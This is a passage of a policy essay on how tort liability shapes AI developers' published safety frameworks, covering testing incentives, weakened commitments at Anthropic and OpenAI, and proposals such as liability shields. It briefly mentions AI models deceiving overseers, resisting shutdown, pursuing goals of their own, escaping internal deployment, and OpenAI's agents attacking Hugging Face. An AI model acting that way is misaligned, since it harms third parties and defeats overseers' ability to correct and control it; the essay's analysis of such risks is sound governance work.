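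The legal risks of a strong promise are also easier to see than its benefits. A lawyer can go through a draft and list the ways the company might break each commitment, but nobody can show that a given commitment will reduce the chance of a disaster from, say, 2 percent to 1.5 percent. So a cautious company may choose a weak framework even when a strong one would have saved it money.

### Investigating less

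Ramakrishnan worries more that developers will avoid learning about dangers in their products. Companies already have commercial reasons not to look too hard, because bad results can hurt sales and attract scrutiny. Liability can add another. A company that tests carefully can cite its testing as evidence of reasonable care, but a test that reveals a danger also gives plaintiffs evidence that the product can cause the harm and that the company knew.

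Proof that a defendant knew of a risk can be very expensive, because courts may award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish conduct such as knowingly disregarding a danger. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a Ford Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind, and the fire killed the driver and badly burned a 13-year-old passenger. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable in such collisions. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge reduced to $3.5 million, and a California appeals court upheld the reduced award.

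Ford was punished for selling the car without fixing the problem, not for running the tests. A company that finds a danger and fixes it has little to fear from its test results. The incentive to avoid testing is strongest when a company suspects that a problem would be very expensive to fix, or that nobody knows how to fix it. Some risks of advanced AI fit that description fairly well. A developer that discovered its best model sometimes deceived its overseers might have no reliable remedy except to withhold the model.

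Ramakrishnan's argument comes from an older debate about toxic products. In 1997 the legal scholar Margaret Berger explained why a corporation might rationally decide that testing its products and disclosing the results was against its interests. Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) similarly described the law as combining "immunity for ignorance" with a "penalty for knowledge."

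The immunity comes from the rules on causation. Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical must produce research showing that the chemical can cause that illness. The manufacturer is usually in the best position to do that research. If it does none, probably nobody else will, and the victim has no case, whereas if it finds a hazard, it gives the victim the missing evidence. Manufacturers also could not count on careful research to protect them, because only some courts gave a complete defense to companies whose research had been as good as the science of the time allowed.

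In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held makers of asbestos insulation to the knowledge of an expert and said they had to test their products. Scientists had been studying asbestos for decades, so Clarence Borel, the insulation worker who sued, could prove that it had made him ill. But a duty to test does not help the victims of a chemical that nobody has studied, because they cannot prove that it made them ill.

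Wagner reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80 percent of the chemicals in commerce. That figure fits the theory, but it does not show how much of the gap was due to liability, and Wagner blames the liability rules only in part. Testing was also expensive, customers could not easily tell which products were safer, and regulators seldom demanded research.

Ignorance should protect AI developers less than it protected chemical companies. Wagner notes that the pattern may not hold when an injury appears immediately after exposure. A hospital knows the same day when its records system fails, and may be able to find the cause in its logs. Experts may also be able to test a saved copy of the model, whereas government studies of whether a chemical caused cancer in animals took about six to eight years each. The comparison with chemicals works better for slow or scattered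 harms, such as the effect of months of chatbot use on people's mental health.

In one respect, AI developers may have less reason to test than chemical companies do. Ramakrishnan points out that federal agencies can demand tests or impose recalls for many dangerous products, which partly offsets the incentive to remain ignorant, and that AI has no comparable system. SB 53's reporting duties add some pressure to test, but a developer that would rather not know something can leave the test that would reveal it out of its framework.

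Replacing negligence with strict liability would not solve this problem. Ramakrishnan notes that evidence of what the developer knew could still lead to punitive damages and persuade juries to award more for pain and suffering. Evidence of causation would also become more dangerous to the developer, because victims would no longer also have to prove negligence. Wagner has since proposed addressing the problem more directly, through liability rules that require companies to investigate what they have chosen not to know (*When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, 2022).

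Ramakrishnan bases the argument about AI on incentives and the history of other products, rather than on data about developers' testing. Developers do still look for serious dangers and sometimes announce them, as OpenAI did when it gave Astra its highest cybersecurity rating. But the tests they decided not to run are much harder to observe.

### Writing less down

Cybersecurity provides better evidence that fear of lawsuits affects what companies put in writing. A company that suffers a breach usually hires outside investigators to find out what happened. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews conducted between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others involved in this work.

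They found that lawyers often took charge of investigations, largely to keep the findings out of later lawsuits. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and it can cover the work of an expert a lawyer hires to help give that advice. But the protection is uncertain. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give its investigators' report to customers who were suing over a data breach.

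Many lawyers responded by avoiding reports altogether. All 23 lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed said they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report, and about half said their standard practice was to tell investigators not to. One lawyer estimated getting a written report in about 75 percent of cases before the Capital One decision and in fewer than 25 percent afterward. An investigator said lawyers requested a formal report in less than 5 percent of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups."

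Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. One described investigators who proposed nine improvements. If the client made only three of them, and a later attack succeeded because one of the other six was missing, the list would become evidence against the client. A specific promise in a safety framework creates the same problem, because a plaintiff can compare it with what the company did.

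This caution had drawbacks. Investigators said that without a written report, technical staff found it harder to persuade managers to pay for improvements, and that spoken advice was lost when employees left. Some lawyers disagreed and thought an oral briefing was enough. The worst failures, from which companies had the most to learn, were also the least likely to produce a full report.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish exactly how common these practices are or what causes them. They recruited many of their lawyers from firms that insurers regularly use, and did not interview companies' general counsel. They sent a summary of their findings to all participants, whose feedback was mostly positive and led to only minor changes.

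The larger problem with applying this study to safety frameworks is that most of the changes happened after a breach, when a lawsuit was already a realistic prospect, whereas a developer writes its framework and tests its models before anything has gone wrong. When Schwarcz and colleagues asked about security work before a breach, most participants thought the danger that companies would avoid it for fear of lawsuits was more theoretical than real. Preventing an attack was worth far more to the company than avoiding a damaging document. Even so, some lawyers toned down alarming assessments, and one told the assessors to leave their assessment as a draft.

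This is good evidence that companies write less down because of liability, but rather weak evidence that they investigate less. It provides little direct evidence about public promises. AI developers may also find it harder to do without records, because their engineers need detailed test results to improve a model. A lawyer could more easily discourage them from writing a memo that explains what those results mean.

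Schwarcz and Wolff later applied these lessons to AI. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), they argue that insurers may avoid collecting detailed information about AI incidents for fear that plaintiffs will obtain it. They also expect insurers to base premiums on crude measures such as a company's revenue and industry, as most cyber insurers do. A developer would then pay the same premium whether its safeguards were strong or weak. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they conclude that insurers may help developers limit their liability without reducing the risk, and they praise California for focusing SB 53 on reporting.

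Trout (2026) replied in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. Trout works for a start-up that sells AI insurance, and so has an interest in the question, but concedes much of the criticism. In cybersecurity, Trout writes, insurers have sometimes provided lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that had been attacked. Trout proposes requiring more disclosure and making it clearer who is liable, which would make it harder for companies to hide bad news.

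The two sides disagree more about what insurers can achieve. Trout says that cyber insurers have begun to scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on questionnaires, and that AI insurers could test models themselves. Even crude premiums would rise as a developer deployed its models more widely, which would discourage some risky activity. This is a reasonable defense of insurance in general, but a premium based on a developer's size would not reward it for making stronger commitments, so the incentive to promise less would remain. Insurers would have to examine the developer's safeguards to change that.

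### When a developer cannot pay

All these incentives weaken if the harm is larger than the developer can pay for. A company cannot lose more than it has, so once a disaster is bad enough to bankrupt it, further harm costs it nothing.

Suppose the developer choosing between the strong and weak frameworks has only $200 million and no insurance. Under the original assumptions, its expected liability falls from $5.6 million to $1.12 million with the strong framework, and from $4.4 million to $880,000 with the weak one. Choosing the weak framework now saves it only $240,000, so it has less reason to weaken its promises. But it also has less reason to prevent accidents. With the strong framework, halving the chance of harm would save this developer $560,000, compared with $2.8 million for a solvent one. Reducing the damage from $1 billion to $300 million would save it nothing, because both amounts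 exceed what it can pay.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles this problem better than strict liability does, because under negligence a careful company may owe nothing. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer worth $5 billion could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion. It can choose among three sets of safeguards:

- basic safeguards, which cost $10 million and leave a 1 percent chance of catastrophe
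- advanced safeguards, which cost $50 million and leave a 0.5 percent chance
- comprehensive safeguards, which cost $200 million and leave a 0.1 percent chance

The comprehensive safeguards would be best for society, since they cost $190 million more than the basic ones and prevent another $1.8 billion of expected harm. But under strict liability, the developer can lose only its $5 billion. Moving from basic to advanced safeguards would cost it $40 million and reduce its expected loss by $25 million, so it would stay with the basic ones.

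Under negligence, a jury might decide that the advanced safeguards were reasonable, and the developer would then owe nothing after a catastrophe. It would pay $50 million in total, compared with $60 million for the basic safeguards plus expected liability, so it would choose the advanced ones. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive safeguards. On these numbers, though, the incentive is too small. Even if the comprehensive safeguards were certain to protect it from liability, the developer would have to spend $190 million more than on the basic ones to avoid an expected loss of $50 million.

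A company's lawyers can use the same reasoning to argue for a strong framework. As Ramakrishnan points out, a general counsel can tell executives that following or exceeding the industry's best practices offers some protection against bankruptcy. This is a reason not to promise less, if the company expects to keep its promises and juries will give it credit for doing so.

Insurance could restore some of the lost incentive, because an insurer that had to pay for a disaster would have a reason to prevent it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists insolvency among the problems that insurance can correct, but warns that insurance also makes companies less careful unless insurers monitor them. Monitoring may be difficult because, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers cannot see which models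 their customers run or check whether customers have the safeguards they claim.

Some disasters would exceed any likely coverage. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Even at $1 million for each death, far less than many American juries award, the damages would be $1 trillion. A developer is unlikely to reword its framework because a judgment might be $2 trillion instead of $1 trillion. Liability should influence the wording most when an accident would be expensive but affordable. For a company as rich as Google, that includes many of the catastrophes covered by SB 53, but a much smaller developer could go bankrupt long before the damage reached $1 billion.

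## Have developers weakened their published commitments, and why?

Some developers have weakened their commitments. Anthropic dropped its best-known promise, to pause if it could not make its models safe enough, and OpenAI said it may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system. But Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have mostly added to their frameworks, and Anthropic and OpenAI have made new commitments too. The companies attribute the weakened commitments to competition, impractical promises and changed views of the risks. None of the five appears to have named liability as a reason, although a company with that motive would be unlikely to say so.

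### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic called its *Responsible Scaling Policy* "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptably low (version 2.2, 2025). Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates the company's own plans from the more demanding safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

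Anthropic's earlier promise to pause was less firm than it sounded, because a footnote contained an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace across versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had reached one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or soon would, without equivalent protection. In a lawsuit over a failure to pause, Anthropic's lawyers would have cited that footnote. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals did less, but it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

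Anthropic kept its existing protections and still commits to maintaining them, but it dropped a commitment about future models. The old policy would have required security strong enough to stop governments from stealing the most capable models, while the new one only recommends this to the industry.

Anthropic also removed a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged in its running notes on the policy (2026) that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult." Anthropic dropped the threshold at about the time it might have had to concede that a model had crossed it. However, it had already chosen to publish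 a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

The new policy also adds commitments. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that it uses only internally. It must commission an outside review of any report that covers highly capable models and withholds important details from the public. It promises to delay development if it is clearly ahead of its competitors with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A plaintiff could easily check the dates of the risk reports. The promise to delay would be much harder to use, because the plaintiff would have to prove what Anthropic knew about its competitors' unreleased models.

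Under the new policy, Anthropic's safety roadmap lists planned improvements that are "not hard commitments but rather public goals," and the company grades its own progress. Given that wording, a judge would probably not let a plaintiff treat a missed goal as a broken promise, though the goal might still show that Anthropic thought a precaution was worth pursuing.

### Anthropic's reasons

When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) blamed ambiguous thresholds, an anti-regulatory political climate and safeguards that one company would struggle to achieve alone. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but even an extensive laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. It also cited a RAND report that calls the highest level of security "currently not possible." Anthropic said it could have defined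 the future safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account, though it is a participant's defense, since Karnofsky works at Anthropic and led the rewrite. Its main explanation is that the old policy was badly designed. If Anthropic found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required a costly pause or slowdown, which created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. Karnofsky does not think this pressure led the company to make any unreasonable calls.

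This pressure resembles the legal "penalty for knowledge" that Wagner described in the chemical industry, except that Anthropic had imposed the penalty on itself. A strict promise can discourage a company from recognizing a danger, even when it expects no lawsuit. That is a real argument for looser promises, but it would be more convincing if outsiders, rather than Anthropic, decided whether a model had crossed a threshold.

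In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the promise to pause. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding, but said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what and who had relied on it. A plaintiff alleging misrepresentation would need those specifics.

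### Smaller revisions at Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, includes a log of changes since 2023. Several loosened a specific commitment:

| Date | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Run full evaluations every three months | Run them every six months, or sooner after a large jump in capability | The short interval produced rushed tests |
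| March 2025 | Define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Reconsider all thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels |
| May 2025 | Exclude only highly sophisticated insiders working for a government from its main security standard | Exclude all sophisticated insiders | Theft by insiders contributed little to the risks the standard addressed |
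| July 2026 | Share unredacted risk reports with all staff who have regular clearance | Share them with at least 200 employees | Some details are too sensitive to share widely in a growing company |

The October 2024 change shows how hard it is to infer a motive from wording. Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It concluded that it needed "to incorporate more flexibility into our policies" and doubled the interval between evaluations. A lawyer worried about lawsuits would have recommended the same change, because a missed deadline is easy to prove. But that lawyer would probably have advised against announcing the lapse, and Anthropic's explanation that rushing tests makes them worse is sensible.

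Anthropic made the May 2025 change in the same month it first put the security standard into effect. Its official reason was a judgment about risk. Karnofsky adds that some staff had understood the standard to require protection even from skilled employees with authorized access, which would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both reasons may be true, but if a skilled employee later stole a model, people harmed as a result could no longer cite a promise to guard against that kind of theft.

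Some recent changes tightened Anthropic's policy. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic now needs the Trust's approval to choose the reviewer. Since July, the company has also had to disclose, at a high level, when it redacts a public report.

### OpenAI and its rivals

OpenAI made its most disputed changes in April 2025, five months before California's governor signed SB 53. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Under the new framework, it would consider releasing a "high" risk model with appropriate safeguards, and a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released something similar.

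The change to the "medium" limit was partly a relabeling. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new ratings mainly describe what a model can do before OpenAI adds safeguards.

The clause about rivals was a more substantial change. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The stated reason is competition, since the clause depends on what a rival does.

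If OpenAI met these conditions and lowered a safeguard, a plaintiff could no longer argue that the company had broken its framework. But the public acknowledgment would prove that OpenAI knew it was taking less care than before. A rival's recklessness is also not a complete defense to negligence, and under *The T.J. Hooper*, a jury could decide that both companies had been careless.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which focuses on three areas, including biological and chemical weapons. The company argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and said it would address it through monitoring, its terms of service and limits on political uses. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing and noted that the top level of the old persuasion category described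 content "strong enough to convince almost anyone" to act on a belief. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models and had left this out of its list of changes.

OpenAI strengthened its commitments after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it said it now trained its most advanced models with no live internet access and could stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. It had already paused training its most capable models for 11 days.

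OpenAI announced these measures while it faced several lawsuits over the attack, and "35 seconds" is unusually easy to check for a safety claim. So legal exposure does not always make a company's commitments vaguer. After a public failure, a company may need specific commitments to reassure customers, regulators and judges. The rule that later safety measures cannot be used to prove earlier negligence also reduces the legal risk of such announcements.

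### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework. The third, in September 2025, added the risk that a model might resist being shut down or modified, as Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported. That version also added "harmful manipulation," five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework. Version 3.1, in April 2026, tightened the framework further. Google and OpenAI face much the same tort law, so their opposite decisions on persuasion probably reflect different views of the risk more than different legal exposure.

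In April 2026, Meta replaced its 2025 framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it called "more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). That is Meta's own description, but the new framework does have a wider scope, adding loss of control to the original's coverage of cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.

SB 53 had a visible effect at xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated August 20, described thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize," wording that barely commits it to using them. On December 31, the day before the law took effect, xAI (2025) published a new version that it said complied with SB 53 and that covered catastrophic risk as the act defines it. The June 2026 version also follows the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice. Because SB 53 requires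 xAI to comply with its framework, the procedures have more force than they had in August 2025, but only where the text commits the company to something definite.

### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI each now have a legal compliance document separate from their voluntary policies. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. It also praised the law for preventing developers from "quietly" abandoning their commitments. Two months later, it publicly gave up its promise to pause.

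In a footnote to version 3.0, Anthropic says that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not as SB 53 defines it, and that it meets the act's requirements elsewhere. This looks like careful legal drafting that should make it harder for California to seek a penalty when Anthropic breaks only the voluntary policy. It protects Anthropic much less in a negligence case, because a plaintiff can generally use any relevant statement by the defendant, whatever the company calls the document.

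OpenAI took the same step in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) said its new Frontier Governance Framework explained how its practices aligned with emerging law in California and Europe. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. Three months earlier, the Midas Project had accused the company of violating SB 53 by breaking the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI may have wanted to limit the risk of such accusations, but it may also have wanted one document to cover both California and European rules.

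In two companies' legal documents, legal rules seem to have kept or restored topics that the companies had left out of their voluntary policies. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, which Williams and Freund say the company removed from its voluntary policy. The risk tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* include harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the persuasion category OpenAI had dropped. The European code requires signatories to consider harmful manipulation.

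### Do outside scores show a decline?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. In the March 2026 version, scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 54 percent, so developers could promise far more without inventing anything new. The study also found the commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept them. But the scores describe the frameworks at a single point in time, so they do not show whether developers have weakened them.

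The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, repeatedly asks expert reviewers to grade companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for their safety frameworks, and xAI and Meta a D+. By the July edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), Meta had risen from sixth to fourth place overall, and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh, with a failing grade. Anthropic again ranked first overall and led five of the six areas, while OpenAI led the other, risk assessment.

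Anthropic still led on safety frameworks after giving up its promise to pause. Reviewers may have valued its new risk reports, or its competitors' frameworks may simply have been worse. The overall rankings also cover conduct well beyond the frameworks, so they are a poor measure of whether developers weakened their promises. xAI's fall in the rankings is still a useful warning, because it came after the company had rewritten its framework to satisfy a statute.

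In a better study, several readers would count the commitments that an outsider could check in every version of each framework, without knowing which company wrote it or when. No such study appears to exist.

### Which explanation fits best?

Competition is the explanation with the most direct support. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic attributed its change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." OpenAI wrote the same concern into its framework. These statements are convincing partly because they reflect badly on companies that had presented themselves as willing to put safety first.

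Developers changed many of the details, such as the testing interval and the highest security levels, because the original promises were impractical. This explanation overlaps with competition. Anthropic could have paused as it had promised, perhaps for years, but this was impractical mainly because the company was unwilling to fall behind. Changed views of the risk best explain OpenAI's decision on persuasion and some of Anthropic's revised thresholds.

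Legal exposure is the explanation with the weakest support. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Karnofsky's much longer defense gives liability as a reason, and no former employee of the five companies appears to have done so publicly. This silence proves little, since a company that admitted to deleting a promise because of lawsuits would give plaintiffs a statement to use against it, and attorney-client privilege would usually protect its lawyers' advice.

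The timing and content of Anthropic's rewrite are better evidence of its motives. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and legislators did not add the framework requirement to SB 53 until that July. Anthropic had also moved its legal compliance into a separate document before it loosened the voluntary policy, so SB 53's penalties were probably not the main reason. Fear of tort suits could still have mattered, since tort law applied throughout, but a lawyer trying to reduce that risk would be unlikely to add reporting deadlines and outside reviews of some risk reports. Anthropic dropped a promise that could have made it fall behind its competitors and added several that are easy to keep and check, a pattern that competition explains much better than liability does.

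When a developer changes its framework after a statute takes effect, neither the statute nor tort law necessarily caused the change. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, but Google DeepMind and Meta strengthened their frameworks within four months of the law taking effect. SB 53 also brought penalties, reporting duties and publicity at the same time, all of which are distinct from the threat of a damages suit by an injured person.

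### What evidence would settle it?

Comparing what companies promise with what they do would help explain why they weakened their commitments. If a developer deletes a promise to run a test but keeps running it, cost was probably not the reason, and legal caution becomes more likely. If it also stops running the test, competition or cost is a better explanation. Outside testers and former employees might know which happened.

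Drafts would be even more informative. A note in which a lawyer wrote that plaintiffs could use a sentence would be direct evidence, but privilege protects that kind of document. Confidential interviews may be more realistic. Schwarcz and colleagues learned from them that many lawyers discouraged written reports after data breaches, and researchers could ask similar questions of the people who draft safety frameworks.

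A major court ruling would allow a further test. Suppose an appeals court decides that a jury may treat a developer's violation of its own safety framework as evidence of negligence. Over the next year, developers that sell mainly in the United States cut their checkable promises from an average of 40 to 30, while those that sell mainly elsewhere cut theirs from 40 to 33. The ruling might then account for about 3 of the 10 promises that the first group dropped, and industry-wide pressures for the other 7. With only about a dozen developers, a single company's rewrite could distort either average, so researchers would also need to read the changes one by one.

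## What rules could keep strong commitments from being punished?

A legislature could keep broken promises out of evidence, reward developers that meet a standard they did not write, or make liability independent of what a developer promised. Shielding any developer that follows its own published framework would probably backfire, because weak frameworks are the easiest to follow. Existing evidence law does little to keep strong commitments from being punished.

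The earlier choice between a strong framework, which the developer breaks 20 percent of the time, and a weak one, which it breaks 5 percent of the time, gives a rough comparison. If both leave the public facing the same risk, and the other numbers are unchanged, the developer's expected liability is:

| Rule | Strong framework | Weak framework |
|---|---|---|
| Present law | $5.6 million | $4.4 million |
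| Courts exclude broken promises | $4 million | $4 million |
| Shield for any framework the developer follows | $2.4 million | $0.6 million |
| Shield only for strong frameworks the developer follows | $2.4 million | $4.4 million |
| Strict liability | $20 million | $20 million |

### Improvements after an injury

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 and section 1151 of California's Evidence Code bar the use of later safety measures to prove negligence, but they do not protect a framework published before the injury. Suppose a developer releases a model in March, promises in June to have outsiders test it, and never does. If the model injures someone in September, the plaintiff can use the June promise. A 1997 amendment made clear that the federal rule covers only measures taken after the injury, so it does not exclude the promise just because it came after the release.

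An improvement is also protected only in lawsuits over injuries that came before it. Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's later claim that it can halt a training job's output within 35 seconds to prove that OpenAI had been careless with its controls in July. But a company that OpenAI's agents attacked a year later could use that claim, because the measure would have come before the injury.

Rule 407 may not protect the investigation behind an improvement. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), a federal appeals court held that the rule covers a company's remedial measures but not its analysis of what went wrong. A court could therefore admit a developer's report on why its agents escaped while excluding evidence of the repairs.

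A legislature could go further and bar plaintiffs from using any broken framework promise to prove negligence. Virginia's traditional refusal to let a company's private rules set the standard of care comes close to this. In the example, the developer would then lose 20 percent of suits whether or not it had broken a promise, so both frameworks would cost it $4 million. If the strong framework reduced risk at all, it would be cheaper, before counting the cost of carrying it out. The main argument for such a bar is the Indiana Supreme Court's worry in *Wright* that companies will stop adopting good rules.

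But the hospital whose network a developer's model broke into would lose some of its best evidence. A compromise would let the hospital use the framework to show that the developer knew of the danger and could have run the test, but not that breaking the promise was itself careless. Jurors might struggle with that distinction, since they would hear about the promise either way.

### A privilege for self-criticism

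Some courts have recognized a privilege for self-critical analysis, which lets organizations withhold candid internal reviews from plaintiffs. The idea goes back to *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal judge in Washington protected the minutes of hospital staff meetings that reviewed patients' care. The judge reasoned that doctors would not criticize one another honestly if their words could be used in a malpractice suit.

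Companies have often asked for the same protection, with little success. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California refused to extend the privilege to a cruise line's routine safety reviews. It reasoned that companies already had enough reasons to look for hazards, including avoiding lawsuits. In *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996), a California appeals court held that the state's courts cannot create the privilege because state law leaves that to the legislature.

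Even where the privilege exists, it would not cover a published framework, because it protects only documents that the organization has kept confidential. It might cover the minutes of the committee that reviewed a failed test. Protecting those minutes would do little to stop developers from promising less, but it could make them more willing to investigate and to record what they find. The lawyers who discouraged written reports after data breaches might have acted differently if they had been sure that plaintiffs would never see the reports.

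The drawback is that plaintiffs need those records. A jury could learn from the framework that a committee reviews every test result, but not what the committee saw. California shields hospital peer review committees' records, but an injured patient can often build a case from the medical chart and an outside doctor's opinion. People injured by AI have fewer substitutes, since outsiders can rarely examine an unreleased model.

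### Ball's private overseers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license several private bodies to write safety standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies, meet its standards and undergo an annual audit. In return, the developer would be immune from tort suits over harm caused by other people's misuse of its models. It would lose this safe harbor if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body withdrew it because the developer had broken the standards.

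Ball compares AI to electricity and telephone networks. If a criminal uses a telephone to defraud thousands of people, the victims cannot sue the phone company. Ball fears that one bad ruling by a judge or jury with no technical expertise could set American developers back in their competition with China. Tort law is also an expensive way to compensate people. By Ball's account, victims receive only about half of the money awarded in tort litigation, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal program for vaccine injuries.

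Ball's proposal is promising on the incentive to promise less, because a developer could not earn the safe harbor with a weak framework of its own. If the private bodies certified only strong frameworks, and a broken promise cost the developer its protection, victims would win 60 percent of suits after a broken promise and none otherwise. The strong framework in the example would cost

0.02 × 0.20 × 0.60 × $1 billion = $2.4 million.

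The weak one would earn no protection and would still cost $4.4 million.

This depends on the private bodies being strict, and developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient one. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent body's license, which would remove the safe harbor from every developer it had certified. Each developer would then have a reason to avoid a body that was too lenient with others. But the commission might be reluctant to impose such a drastic penalty on a body that had certified half the industry, and developers would know that.

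A second problem is that a safe harbor may give developers little reason to exceed its standard. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a state study of AI policy, Weil and Arnold (2025) object to safe harbors based on fairly light measures such as transparency and outside verification. They say such safe harbors would be historically unusual and would greatly weaken a company's incentive to take precautions that nobody expressly requires. A certified developer that thought of a better test would get no further protection from misuse claims by running it.

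Ball suggests softer versions of the shield. The full shield might apply only to incidents below some limit, such as $500 million in property damage. Above the limit, courts could presume that the developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proves otherwise. A presumption could also replace the shield entirely. This last option seems easier to defend, because victims with strong evidence could still win, and showing that the developer broke a promise would be an obvious way to rebut the presumption.

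In an earlier Hyperdimensional essay, *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball considered a safe harbor for companies that meet industry best practices. A start-up with a better idea could ignore those practices and risk being held liable. Ball worried that courts tend to erode such legal limits over time. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses that reasonably follow a recognized cybersecurity standard, such as NIST's, a similar defense to tort suits over data breaches.

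None of this would affect the hospital or Hugging Face. Ball would preserve liability when a developer's own use of a model causes harm, and gives the example of a model that escapes from an internal deployment. The proposal would matter much more to people suing over a shooting that a chatbot allegedly helped to plan.

### Illinois SB 3444

A 2026 Illinois bill shows what can go wrong when developers earn a shield by following a framework they wrote themselves. Cutinello, a reporter for an Illinois political news service, describes Senate Bill 3444 as an initiative of OpenAI. Under the bill's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it:

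- did not cause them intentionally or recklessly
- published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model
- published a transparency report when it released the model

A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused by certain weapons or by a model's autonomous criminal conduct. Smaller harms would stay under ordinary tort law. A careless developer could therefore owe compensation to the families of 90 people killed by its model, but might owe nothing if the model killed 100.

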